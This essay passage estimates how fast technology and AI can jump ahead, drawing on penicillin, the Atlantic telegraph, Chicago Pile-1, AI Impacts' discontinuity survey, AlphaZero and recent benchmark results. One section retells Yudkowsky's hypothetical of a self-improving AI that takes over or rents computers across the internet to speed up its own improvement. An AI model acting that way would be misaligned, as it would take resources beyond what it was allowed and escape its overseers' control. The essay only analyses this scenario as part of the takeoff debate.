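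A team in Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began studying penicillin in 1939. On 25 May 1940 they gave eight mice a deadly dose of bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive. The decisive test took less than a day, but it came almost 12 years after Fleming's observation.

A faster or more persistent researcher would probably have saved much of the more than ten years between Fleming's discovery of penicillin and the Oxford team's test of it. But Fleming's crude extract may have been too weak for that test, and the Oxford team first had to find a way to purify it.

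The team also struggled to make enough penicillin to treat people. In February 1941 they treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved within days. The team recovered some of the penicillin from his urine, but the supply still ran out, and he died in March. American researchers then found better strains of the mould, better food for it and ways to grow it in large tanks. By the summer of 1944 manufacturers could supply Allied troops, and from 1945 American civilians could buy penicillin in pharmacies.

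Tests in mice had shown very quickly that the drug was worth making. Fast minds could have suggested many improvements in advance, but each batch of mould still took days to grow, and manufacturers had to build the tanks. Many strains could be tested at the same time, so more people and better plans might have made this stage much shorter than three years.

### What can a list of fast projects show?

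Collison's list has 24 entries, including the P-80, Git and COVID-19 vaccines. Many of the others are construction projects, such as the Empire State Building, which took 410 days. The list also includes new businesses, a new island in San Francisco Bay and the growth of Shenzhen in China. It is good evidence that people can sometimes work much faster than usual, but not of how often they do, because Collison chose the projects for being fast.

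If one project in 1,000 took a tenth of the usual time, 100,000 projects would include 100 of these fast ones, enough to fill Collison's list four times. The other 99,900 would have gone no faster than usual.

The list also leaves out fast projects that failed. In March 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple apparatus at room temperature. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment as quickly as others had tested fission, and within about six weeks many physicists had concluded that the claim was wrong.

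Accounts of fast projects often leave out the preparation too. Collison says that Ken Thompson wrote the first version of the Unix operating system in three weeks, but Thompson had already spent years working on Multics, a larger system that influenced Unix. NASA launched Apollo 8 towards the Moon 134 days after deciding to send it there, but NASA already had the rocket and the spacecraft. It would be just as reasonable to count from 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, in which case the project took more than seven years.

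People can also remember a project as faster than it was. The physicist Michael Pupin was one of the first Americans to experiment with X-rays. He wrote in his autobiography that he took an X-ray photograph on 2 January 1896, three days before news of the discovery appeared in Vienna. Monville and Dondelinger find that he began on 1 February. He also remembered photographing a lawyer's hand, full of lead shot, with an exposure of "a few seconds", while reports from the time gave 20 minutes or an hour.

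Some comparisons in *Fast* suggest that procedure and organisation cause a lot of delay. France took 1,975 days from approving its first high-speed railway to opening it. California set up an authority for a high-speed railway in 1996, and Collison gives 2033 as the estimated completion date for the first phase, about 13,000 days later. The projects differ, and the French figure is counted from a later stage, but better organisation could plausibly make such a project several times faster. To finish the French line in ten days, its builders would have had to work almost 200 times faster.

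Collison chose his examples because they were unusually fast, which makes the list more useful for testing the fourth premise. If new technologies often went from idea to use within days, the list should contain some. Only four new inventions on it had a first version in under a month. Three are software (JavaScript, Unix and Git), and regulators didn't authorise the fourth, Moderna's vaccine, until ten months after the first batch. The Berlin Airlift began two days after the Soviet blockade, but it used existing aircraft.

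Of the new machines on the list, the one built in the least time is the *Spirit of St. Louis*, the aeroplane Charles Lindbergh flew from New York to Paris in 1927. He and the engineer Donald Hall designed and built it in 60 days. To work out how much fuel it needed, they measured the route with a piece of string on a globe at the public library. Lindbergh got 3,600 miles, and Hall calculated that the flight would take 400 gallons. A much faster thinker could have worked out the distance without going to the library, but someone would still have had to build the aeroplane.

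## How often has a technology jumped ahead of its trend, and can a threshold be crossed in hours?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) is a better guide than Collison's list to how often technology moves unusually fast. AI Impacts, a research group founded by people from MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, looked for sudden jumps in long-running measures of technology, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

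AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of discontinuous progress, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some came from friends, Facebook and Quora, and others from people hoping for a reward, which Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports was $50 to $500 for strong examples. Researchers then searched for relevant data. If someone had suggested that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, they might have looked for data on hook strength and on how many fish one hook could catch. They didn't finish investigating about fifty of the suggestions, often because they couldn't find data.

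To compare jumps in such different things, the group converts them into years of progress at the earlier rate:

size of jump = (new record − old record) / earlier progress per year − years since the old record

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. The group calls any jump of more than ten years a discontinuity, and a jump of at least 100 years a large one. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend. If the earlier records are few or erratic, even an enormous jump may not count as robust.

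Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events caused large, robust discontinuities and another 53 caused smaller or less robust ones. She mentions 37 trends at the start of her post and 38 in the summary, and the group's tables use 38.

The 63 events produced 88 discontinuities, since one event can set records on several measures. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for instance, counts once for passengers and once for military payloads. An earlier summary, which a reader quoted under the forum post *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*, gives 68 discontinuities, including 37 jumps of more than 100 years, compared with 39 of that size in the final count. AI Impacts was still adding trends until shortly before Grace's post, which probably explains most of the difference.

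| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Unknown |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Almost 4 years from keel to launch |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A year from the first attempt |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 8 more years |
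| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | About 2 years |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | 15 years after the first aeroplane |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | 4 years of building |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | 6½ years after the discovery of fission |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | About 500 | 3 years from the decision to build it |
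| YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | A year after the first material of its kind |

The last column depends on when one starts counting, but none of the starting points is especially early. Most of these jumps took years of work, and the size of a jump is a poor predictor of how long it took.

### The Atlantic telegraph

Until August 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship. The fastest steamers travelled at about 14 knots and took around nine days. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took about 16 hours to pass through the new cable. At that rate, a 140-character message, the length AI Impacts chose for its comparison, would take about four hours, roughly 50 times faster than by ship.

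Fifty times 14 knots is 700 knots. If the record for ships had kept rising by a third of a knot each year, it would have taken about 2,000 years to reach that speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the jump at 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The figure of 2,085 years only describes the size of the jump, since no ship was ever going to reach 700 knots. It also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. If ships had been getting 2 percent faster each year, a 50-fold gain would have taken about 200 years. Similarly, the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13 if one assumes that ships were already growing along the accelerating curve that fits the Royal Navy's records.

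The cable's advantage also depended on message length. Grace calculates that a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) recounts that an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the weak signals, which destroyed the cable's insulation after about 400 messages. Estimates of how long the cable lasted range from three to six weeks.

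Lasting transatlantic telegraph service began in July 1866, on the fifth attempt. Much of the delay came from a lack of money after the early failures. In 1865 the cable snapped after the crew had laid more than 1,000 miles of it, and its promoter, Cyrus Field, had to set up a new company to try again. People were sending messages less than a day after the ship arrived with the 1866 cable. The time for a short message to cross the Atlantic fell from over a week to hours or less in that day, but the project had taken nine years.

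The survey dates most of its records only by year, so it can't distinguish a jump that took hours from one that took months. Finding out whether any jump happened within days requires looking at the individual histories.

The superconductor was probably the quickest of the ten. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who had been studying oxides since 1983, found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature. Paul Chu's group in Houston took up the work late that year. By the end of January 1987, Chu and his collaborators in Alabama had a related ceramic that worked above 90 kelvin.

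Finding the material took about three months. Researchers could try many recipes in that time because mixing and baking a new sample takes about a day and testing it takes hours. A group that made better guesses might have found the material within a week or two of the first discovery. Turning it into something useful took much longer. The ceramic is brittle, and manufacturers needed well over a decade to make long wires from it.

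### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends it studied, or 32 percent. On average, these jumps made up 14 percent of a trend's total progress. But the group had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as something like an upper bound.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they wrote it. He read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24 percent of the sample. Aviation is one of the 12, and he credits the Wright brothers in his notes in *Added techprior database* (2020).

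Sempere relied on judgment instead of measurements, and he suspects that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four, or 8 percent. A commenter from AI Impacts noted that the group had examined seven of the technologies Sempere rated as big jumps and had found a discontinuity in only three.

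The same commenter objected that the categories vary in breadth. Robotics includes many different machines, any of which might have jumped ahead of its trend, while condoms are a single product. Sempere divided his sample into broad and narrow technologies and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each. With only 50 technologies, though, he could easily have missed a real difference.

Sempere also uses "discontinuity" loosely. He includes radar, although engineers improved it through several versions during the Second World War, because overall progress was so fast. So even his higher figure isn't an estimate of how often a technology changes within days. Among the technologies that had big jumps, the average wait before the jump was 88 years and the shortest was 13, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever was later.

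Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, looks at what happens around such a jump. Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts survey, noticed four patterns:

- The first version is almost always of very little practical use. The first laser didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.
- Progress often speeds up afterwards. Doctors used a laser for successful eye surgery within 18 months of its invention.
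- Less famous advances usually come shortly before. Steamships cut the time to cross the Atlantic by a factor of four during the century in which the telegraph and the aeroplane first crossed it.
- Experts disagree about what will work until someone does it. The telegraph's designers disagreed about how signals travel along a very long cable, which contributed to its failure.

Korzekwa thinks there is roughly a 50 percent chance that at least one of these patterns is mostly wrong. His examples come largely from the survey, so they favour technologies with a recognisable first version and an obvious measure of success. He might have found different patterns if he had included mobile phones, which improved gradually over decades.

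If the first pattern holds, an invention that succeeds suddenly usually still needs much more work before anyone can use it. Korzekwa's clearest exception is the first nuclear weapon. Bomb material was so scarce and expensive that the builders had a strong reason to make the first bomb work as a weapon, instead of building a crude demonstration and improving it.

### How a chain reaction starts

Nuclear reactions are also the standard example of a sudden change that follows slow preparation. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape, some are absorbed without causing fission, and some split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If 1,000 nuclei split in one generation, 1,000 × k split in the next.

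The reaction dies out if k is below 1, because each generation is smaller than the last, and grows if k is above 1. Even tiny differences in k compound over many generations. A reaction that starts with 1,000 fissions will, after 10,000 generations, have less than one fission per generation at k = 0.999 and about 22 million at k = 1.001.

How quickly this happens depends on the length of a generation. In a reactor built from graphite and uranium, most neutrons cause another fission within about a thousandth of a second. But about 0.65 percent of them come from the decay of the fission fragments, roughly 13 seconds later on average. These delayed neutrons raise the average length of a generation to about 0.085 seconds.

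The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, ran at a k of about 1.0006, so its reaction needed about 1,155 generations to double. That took a little over a minute and a half, close to the usual figure of two minutes, but would have taken about a second without delayed neutrons. Delayed neutrons give operators time to react as long as k stays below about 1.0065. Above that, the reaction can grow without them. A bomb's k is far higher, and it releases nearly all of its energy in less than a millionth of a second.

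Enrico Fermi's group built the pile under the stands of a football field in about two weeks. It had 57 layers and contained about 350 tonnes of graphite, 37 tonnes of uranium oxide and nearly 6 tonnes of uranium metal. At 3.25 on the afternoon of 2 December 1942, according to people who were there, Fermi had the last control rod pulled out another foot. The neutron count rose and didn't level off. He shut the pile down at 3.53, when it was producing about half a watt.

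At two minutes each, another 31 doublings would have taken the pile to a million kilowatts in about an hour, but it would have overheated and wrecked itself long before then. The physicists had several ways to stop it, including a man with an axe who could cut the rope that held up an emergency rod.

Fermi's group could also predict roughly which layer would bring k to the threshold of 1, by measuring how the neutron count grew as they added layers. Uranium emits a few neutrons on its own, and below the threshold each of these starts a chain that eventually dies out. The average chain has 1 / (1 − k) neutrons, so it has 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99.

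### Yudkowsky's argument from thresholds

Yudkowsky thinks an AI could cross a similar threshold. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he pointed out that adding uranium to a pile can start a runaway reaction even though each atom behaves exactly as before. He then imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take 50 years. If it takes over computers across the internet, or rents more of them, the same program might suddenly improve itself much faster.

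If 10,000 times as much computing made the work 10,000 times faster, 50 years of changes would take less than two days. But Yudkowsky allows that it might make the work only ten times faster, and the changes would then take five years. In that case, the AI could make that much progress in days only if its early improvements made the later ones much quicker.

He also argued that a self-improving system will probably either stall or explode, because growth at a comfortable human pace would require an unlikely coincidence. His mathematical example is growth proportional to what has already accumulated, as with compound interest:

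growth per year = m × current level

This equation allows growth at any speed. The level doubles every year if m is about 0.7 and every ten years if m is about 0.07, and the equation doesn't make either value more likely. Showing that growth would take days requires evidence about m.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat log, Yudkowsky used the pile to answer the claim that weaker versions come before powerful ones. He agreed that an almost critical pile came first, but said it existed only "one hour earlier". The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. So he thinks someone looking back could always find a precursor, even if it had no important effects and gave nobody a useful warning.

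His claim about the pile is right if it refers to withdrawing the last control rod. But Fermi and his colleagues had already built about thirty smaller piles, and had learned a great deal from them about how close they were to a self-sustaining chain reaction.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano argues that an extremely capable AI will be preceded by a slightly worse one that is already useful enough to change the world. He expects this partly because technologies usually improve gradually, and partly because people will try to build any intermediate version they can profit from. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Christiano defines "fast" by how quickly world output doubles, so he doesn't necessarily mean days.

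Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky points out that people are far better at technology than chimpanzees, although their brains are built in much the same way. He concludes that a small change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so it could easily miss a simple change that would have helped. He expects AI companies to find such changes earlier because they are trying to make their systems useful.

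The AI Impacts survey gives Christiano some support. Jumps were most common in features that weren't the main point of the technology, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in such product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, mainly to frighten Parisians. Engineers could perhaps have built something like either one earlier if anyone had wanted it enough.

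Only three of the survey's metrics covered a technology's overall value, including its cost. None of them had a discontinuity, but they were hard to measure. One was the cost of explosive power. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than ordinary explosives, but they may not have been much cheaper for the same energy. Yudkowsky would reply that the cost didn't matter, since one aeroplane could now destroy a city.

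The speed record for crossing the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can lead to a sudden jump. Aeroplanes flew faster and farther each year, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace notes that the first Flyer's top speed, about 30 miles per hour, was roughly the average speed of the fastest liners six years later. By 1919 aeroplanes had improved so much that the first to cross non-stop was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

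Missiles had to cross a similar threshold. A missile that coasts for most of its flight can cross an ocean only if it reaches about 7,000 knots. Grace explains that someone who had followed the progress of rockets could therefore have predicted the jump. This supports Christiano's view, but making such a prediction requires watching the right trend and knowing where the threshold is. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows this for AI.

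Their most direct disagreement is about self-improvement. Christiano says an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that feedback can behave very differently just below and just above a threshold, as with a k of 0.999 versus 1.001. The mediocre AI, he argues, might therefore come only a month or an hour earlier.

Alexander doubts the comparison because an AI doesn't lose improvements the way a pile loses neutrons. If it can keep finding improvements at all, it will eventually become much more capable. That is fair, but improvements may get harder to find, which could have a similar effect. One could define k for research as the number of further, equally valuable improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, the AI's own contribution fades and progress depends on people adding new ideas.

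On this definition, people would probably see a large acceleration before the threshold. At k = 0.5, each idea people contribute eventually leads to two improvements, counting the original one. At k = 0.9 it leads to ten, and at k = 0.99 to a hundred. People would notice a tenfold acceleration in research. But if k rose from 0.5 to 1 within a few weeks, they would have little time to respond, and many of the later improvements would not yet have happened when k crossed the threshold. So Christiano is probably right that there would be intermediate stages, but this doesn't show that they would last for years.

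### How long did the whole process take?

| Case | Preparation | Crossing the threshold | First practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 | Almost 4 years from the discovery of fission | Less than half an hour | Nearly 2 years later, to make plutonium, and 11½ years later, to supply a power grid |
| Wright Flyer | Over 4 years | 12 seconds | About 6 years later, as a military aeroplane |
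| Atomic bomb | 6½ years from the discovery of fission | Less than a millionth of a second | 3 weeks after the first test |
| Second Atlantic telegraph | 9 years from the first attempt | Less than a day | At once |

A technology can cross a threshold in hours, or even in a fraction of a second. But in each case, people had spent years building it. They knew roughly what they were trying to do, so the crossing surprised them less than it surprised outsiders.

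The Wrights began studying flight in 1899, flew gliders from 1900 and tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel in 1901. On 17 December 1903 their first powered flight covered 120 feet, and the longest that day lasted 59 seconds. Wind then wrecked the Flyer, and it never flew again. By October 1905 they could stay in the air for more than half an hour, and the US Army bought an aeroplane from them in 1909. The gliders support Yudkowsky's view, since none could do the job of a powered aeroplane even badly. But the first Flyer couldn't do much of that job either, so the weaker version that Christiano expects came just after the threshold.

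The pile was even further from practical use, since its half a watt of power wouldn't light a torch. A large reactor began making plutonium for weapons in September 1944, and an experimental one lit four light bulbs in December 1951. The first reactor to supply a power grid started in the Soviet Union in June 1954. Larger reactors needed cooling, shielding and fuel that could survive for months, which Fermi's pile hadn't needed because it produced so little heat.

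The atomic bomb is the best example for Yudkowsky. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, 21 days after the first nuclear test. That test was of a plutonium bomb, while the Hiroshima bomb used uranium and a simpler design that its builders had never tested in full. For people outside the secret project, the change was about as sudden as possible. But the project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, mostly for factories to produce the explosive material.

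An AI could differ from all of these because the equipment might already exist. If a program running in large data centres crossed a threshold in its ability to do research, it could use that ability on its own software without anyone first building a power station. It could still need factories and laboratories for physical technology. Yudkowsky says that people can already design a vaccine in a day, and he describes the delays outside the design process as bureaucratic. But in Moderna's case, procedure took up less than half of the time between the first injection and authorisation.

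Even in software, crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee rapid growth. The reaction rate in Chicago Pile-1 doubled in about two minutes, although k was barely above 1, because each generation of neutrons lasted less than a tenth of a second. If one round of AI research took three months, output would double in about 22 months at a k of 1.1. For output to double within a day at the same k, each round would have to take about three hours.

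## How long have machines taken to pass from human to superhuman performance?

Machines have overtaken people at many tasks, and the time this took depends on whether one measures a single training run or the whole research field. A training run is one continuous stretch of practice, which may leave a program far better than anyone alive. The field's time also includes all the programs people built and abandoned before that run. In the board game Go, one run took a day and a half to surpass a program that had beaten a champion, while the field took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the top.

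### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, in March 2016. Both versions had first learned from records of expert human games. In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any. Its training repeats four steps:

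1. The program plays against itself. In each position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses those suggestions to try out 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion.
3. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to see who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the results. The next search is then stronger.

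The run began with random moves and continued without human intervention. After three hours the program was still capturing stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The program had passed through almost the whole range of human skill in about 33 hours. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert moves. That network played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours.

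AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days. At three games a day, a person would need almost 4,500 years to play that many. If an average game lasts 200 moves, playing all the games one after another would have taken more than 12 years, so the computers must have played about 1,500 games at once.

AlphaGo Zero's three days of training do not include a preliminary run that DeepMind used to tune the search. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days, and that network beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, another version that had learned partly from human games, had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

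Two months later, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied almost the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They called the program AlphaZero and trained a separate copy for each game.

| Program and game | Games in the full run | Length of the run | Earlier program it passed | Time to pass it |
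|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo, 2016 version | 36 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo, 2016 version | 8 hours |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 4 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | Under 2 hours |

In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, so it must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human, so AlphaZero had probably passed the best human players well before it passed Stockfish, four hours into training.

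These times depend on the hardware as well as the method. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. One of the 5,000 chips alone would have needed more than two years to play the games that AlphaZero played in its first four hours of chess training.

### What did Yudkowsky and Hanson make of it?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero's performance as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected that no single project could pull far ahead, because progress would depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. It was also simpler than earlier versions, and a single laboratory built it.

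Yudkowsky also pointed out that in two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far out of professionals' reach, without any AI needing to improve itself. He admitted that he had lost money betting against such rapid gains.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and those skills didn't bring them anywhere near general intelligence. Most software problems take complicated combinations of tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. For Hanson, the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He didn't think success with one simple tool could be much evidence about that, though he agreed that neither view was easy to disprove.

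Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo isn't a general AI, but pointed out that people had the same rules and board and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He wanted anyone who thinks facts about the outside world are much harder to learn to write that assumption down, so that everyone could look for evidence against it. The assumption is close to Kelly's claim that research needs feedback from the world.

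AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists evidence that could change Hanson's mind, including big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero seems to be one, at least within Go. Later developments gave some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Large language models use one fairly simple design for an enormous range of tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But they get much of their ability from text that people spent centuries writing, so the accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without has mattered a great deal elsewhere.

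### Why is Go so quick to learn?

*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) argues that Go is among the easiest kinds of problem for a learning program, and is hard only because it has so many possible moves. Both players can see the whole board, and nothing depends on chance. The rules are exact, so a simulated game is as good as a real one, and a computer can play as many as its owners can pay for. Go therefore meets every condition for replacing a slow experiment with a simulation.

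A program can also score a finished game of Go instantly. Human players sometimes stop before all the boundaries are settled, and their scoring rules don't always give a clear result then. So during training, DeepMind used a version of the rules that a program can apply to any final position.

Go also suits the kind of neural network DeepMind used, because the same rules apply everywhere on the board. Chess suits it less well, since pawns move only forwards and a queen can cross the board in one move. But AlphaZero learned chess within hours too, so exact rules and automatic scoring probably matter more than how well the game suits the network.

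Most research has neither. If each of AlphaGo Zero's games were a laboratory experiment that took a day, 1,000 laboratories would need more than 13 years to run them all. A more efficient learner might need far fewer. If a professional Go player reaches the top after 20,000 games, for example, the same laboratories could run that many experiments in 20 days. But that would work only if no experiment had to wait for the result of another, whereas a player learns from each game before starting the next.

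### How long did whole fields take?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both suggested that the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is tiny on the full scale of possible intelligence. If so, machines might cross it very quickly. AI Impacts has tried to measure how long machines took to cross it at particular tasks. It looked at chess, Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft and ImageNet, a test in which programs identify what is in a photograph.

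| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional level | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 years |

The starting dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its date from a diagram whose sources it couldn't find. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) establishes only that programs reached beginner level before 1961, which would make the crossing at least 33 years long. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses because early Go programs didn't play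 in tournaments. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, people have tested programs for some tasks only against experts, so there may be no record of when those programs passed the average person.

The estimates also use different end points. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a chess match in 1997, but AI Impacts uses 2006 as the end point, when a program's rating reached 2,902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2,851. Using 1997 would make the chess figure 40 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) stops at high professional level, so passing the best players may have taken longer. AI Impacts' short ImageNet figure covers a narrower range, since even an untrained person can recognise most things in a photograph.

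The question for a fast takeoff is how long AI takes to surpass a skilled researcher, so the relevant time is from professional to superhuman level, rather than from beginner level. In Go, that took about 15 months, from AlphaGo's win against Fan Hui in October 2015 to its 60 online wins in January 2017. In chess, it took 23 years, from 1983, when a program called Belle reached master strength, to 2006, when programs clearly passed the best human rating.

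Much of the difference probably comes from hardware and money. In the 1980s no computer could have played millions of practice games in a few hours, whatever program it ran. By 2015 there were chips fast enough to do this, and DeepMind could also draw on a search method from 2006. A field can spend decades on a task and then finish it in a little over a year once it has the hardware, money and methods it lacked.

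### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

AI systems went from very low to very high scores in months on two tests from 2025 and 2026 that cover more kinds of thinking than a board game does.

FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98.

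The last figure comes from a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch AI released in June 2026 after an audit found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised all scores. The first and last figures therefore aren't strictly comparable, and some early models may have lost marks for right answers. But scores had already risen from about 5 to 38 percent before the correction.

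OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the answers to 28 of the 48 problems in the older set. Having the answers doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back.

Nobody seems to have measured how well people do on Tier 4. Mathematicians wrote the problems and their solutions, so together they could presumably solve nearly all of the problems, given time. A single mathematician would probably do much worse, because the problems come from different specialities. Astra's score is therefore probably superhuman in breadth, but it doesn't show that Astra is better than the best specialist in any one area.

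ARC-AGI-3 does have a human comparison. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, says people can solve all the environments. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 percent in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent in September. It also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels.

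The 62.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that runs a model during the test. This harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. Once written, better software around an existing model can sometimes produce a large gain immediately, without a new training run.

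These rises took 14 months and about six months, far less than the decades that chess and Go took. But the periods are measured from different starting points. AI Impacts measures chess progress from one of the first chess programs, whereas test designers usually choose problems that current AI systems only just fail. Language models had been getting better at mathematics for years before Tier 4 existed. The scores also come from a series of models, some by rival companies, so they don't show one system improving itself.

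Neither FrontierMath nor ARC-AGI-3 measures research ability. A FrontierMath problem has a known answer, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that the prompt states what type of answer to give. A researcher has to choose the question, often without knowing whether it has an answer, and then convince others that the result is right. In ARC-AGI-3 the player sees the effect of each action immediately, while a biologist may wait months for the result of an experiment. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. AI systems' performance on real research tasks is better evidence of their research ability.

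### Could human-level AI become superhuman in one training run?

A human-level AI could improve at parts of mathematics through practice, much as Go programs did. A computer can check a formal proof, often within seconds, so the AI could attempt millions of problems in a few days. It is quite plausible that this training would make it far better than any mathematician at proving theorems, although its choice of which theorems are worth proving would be harder to score.

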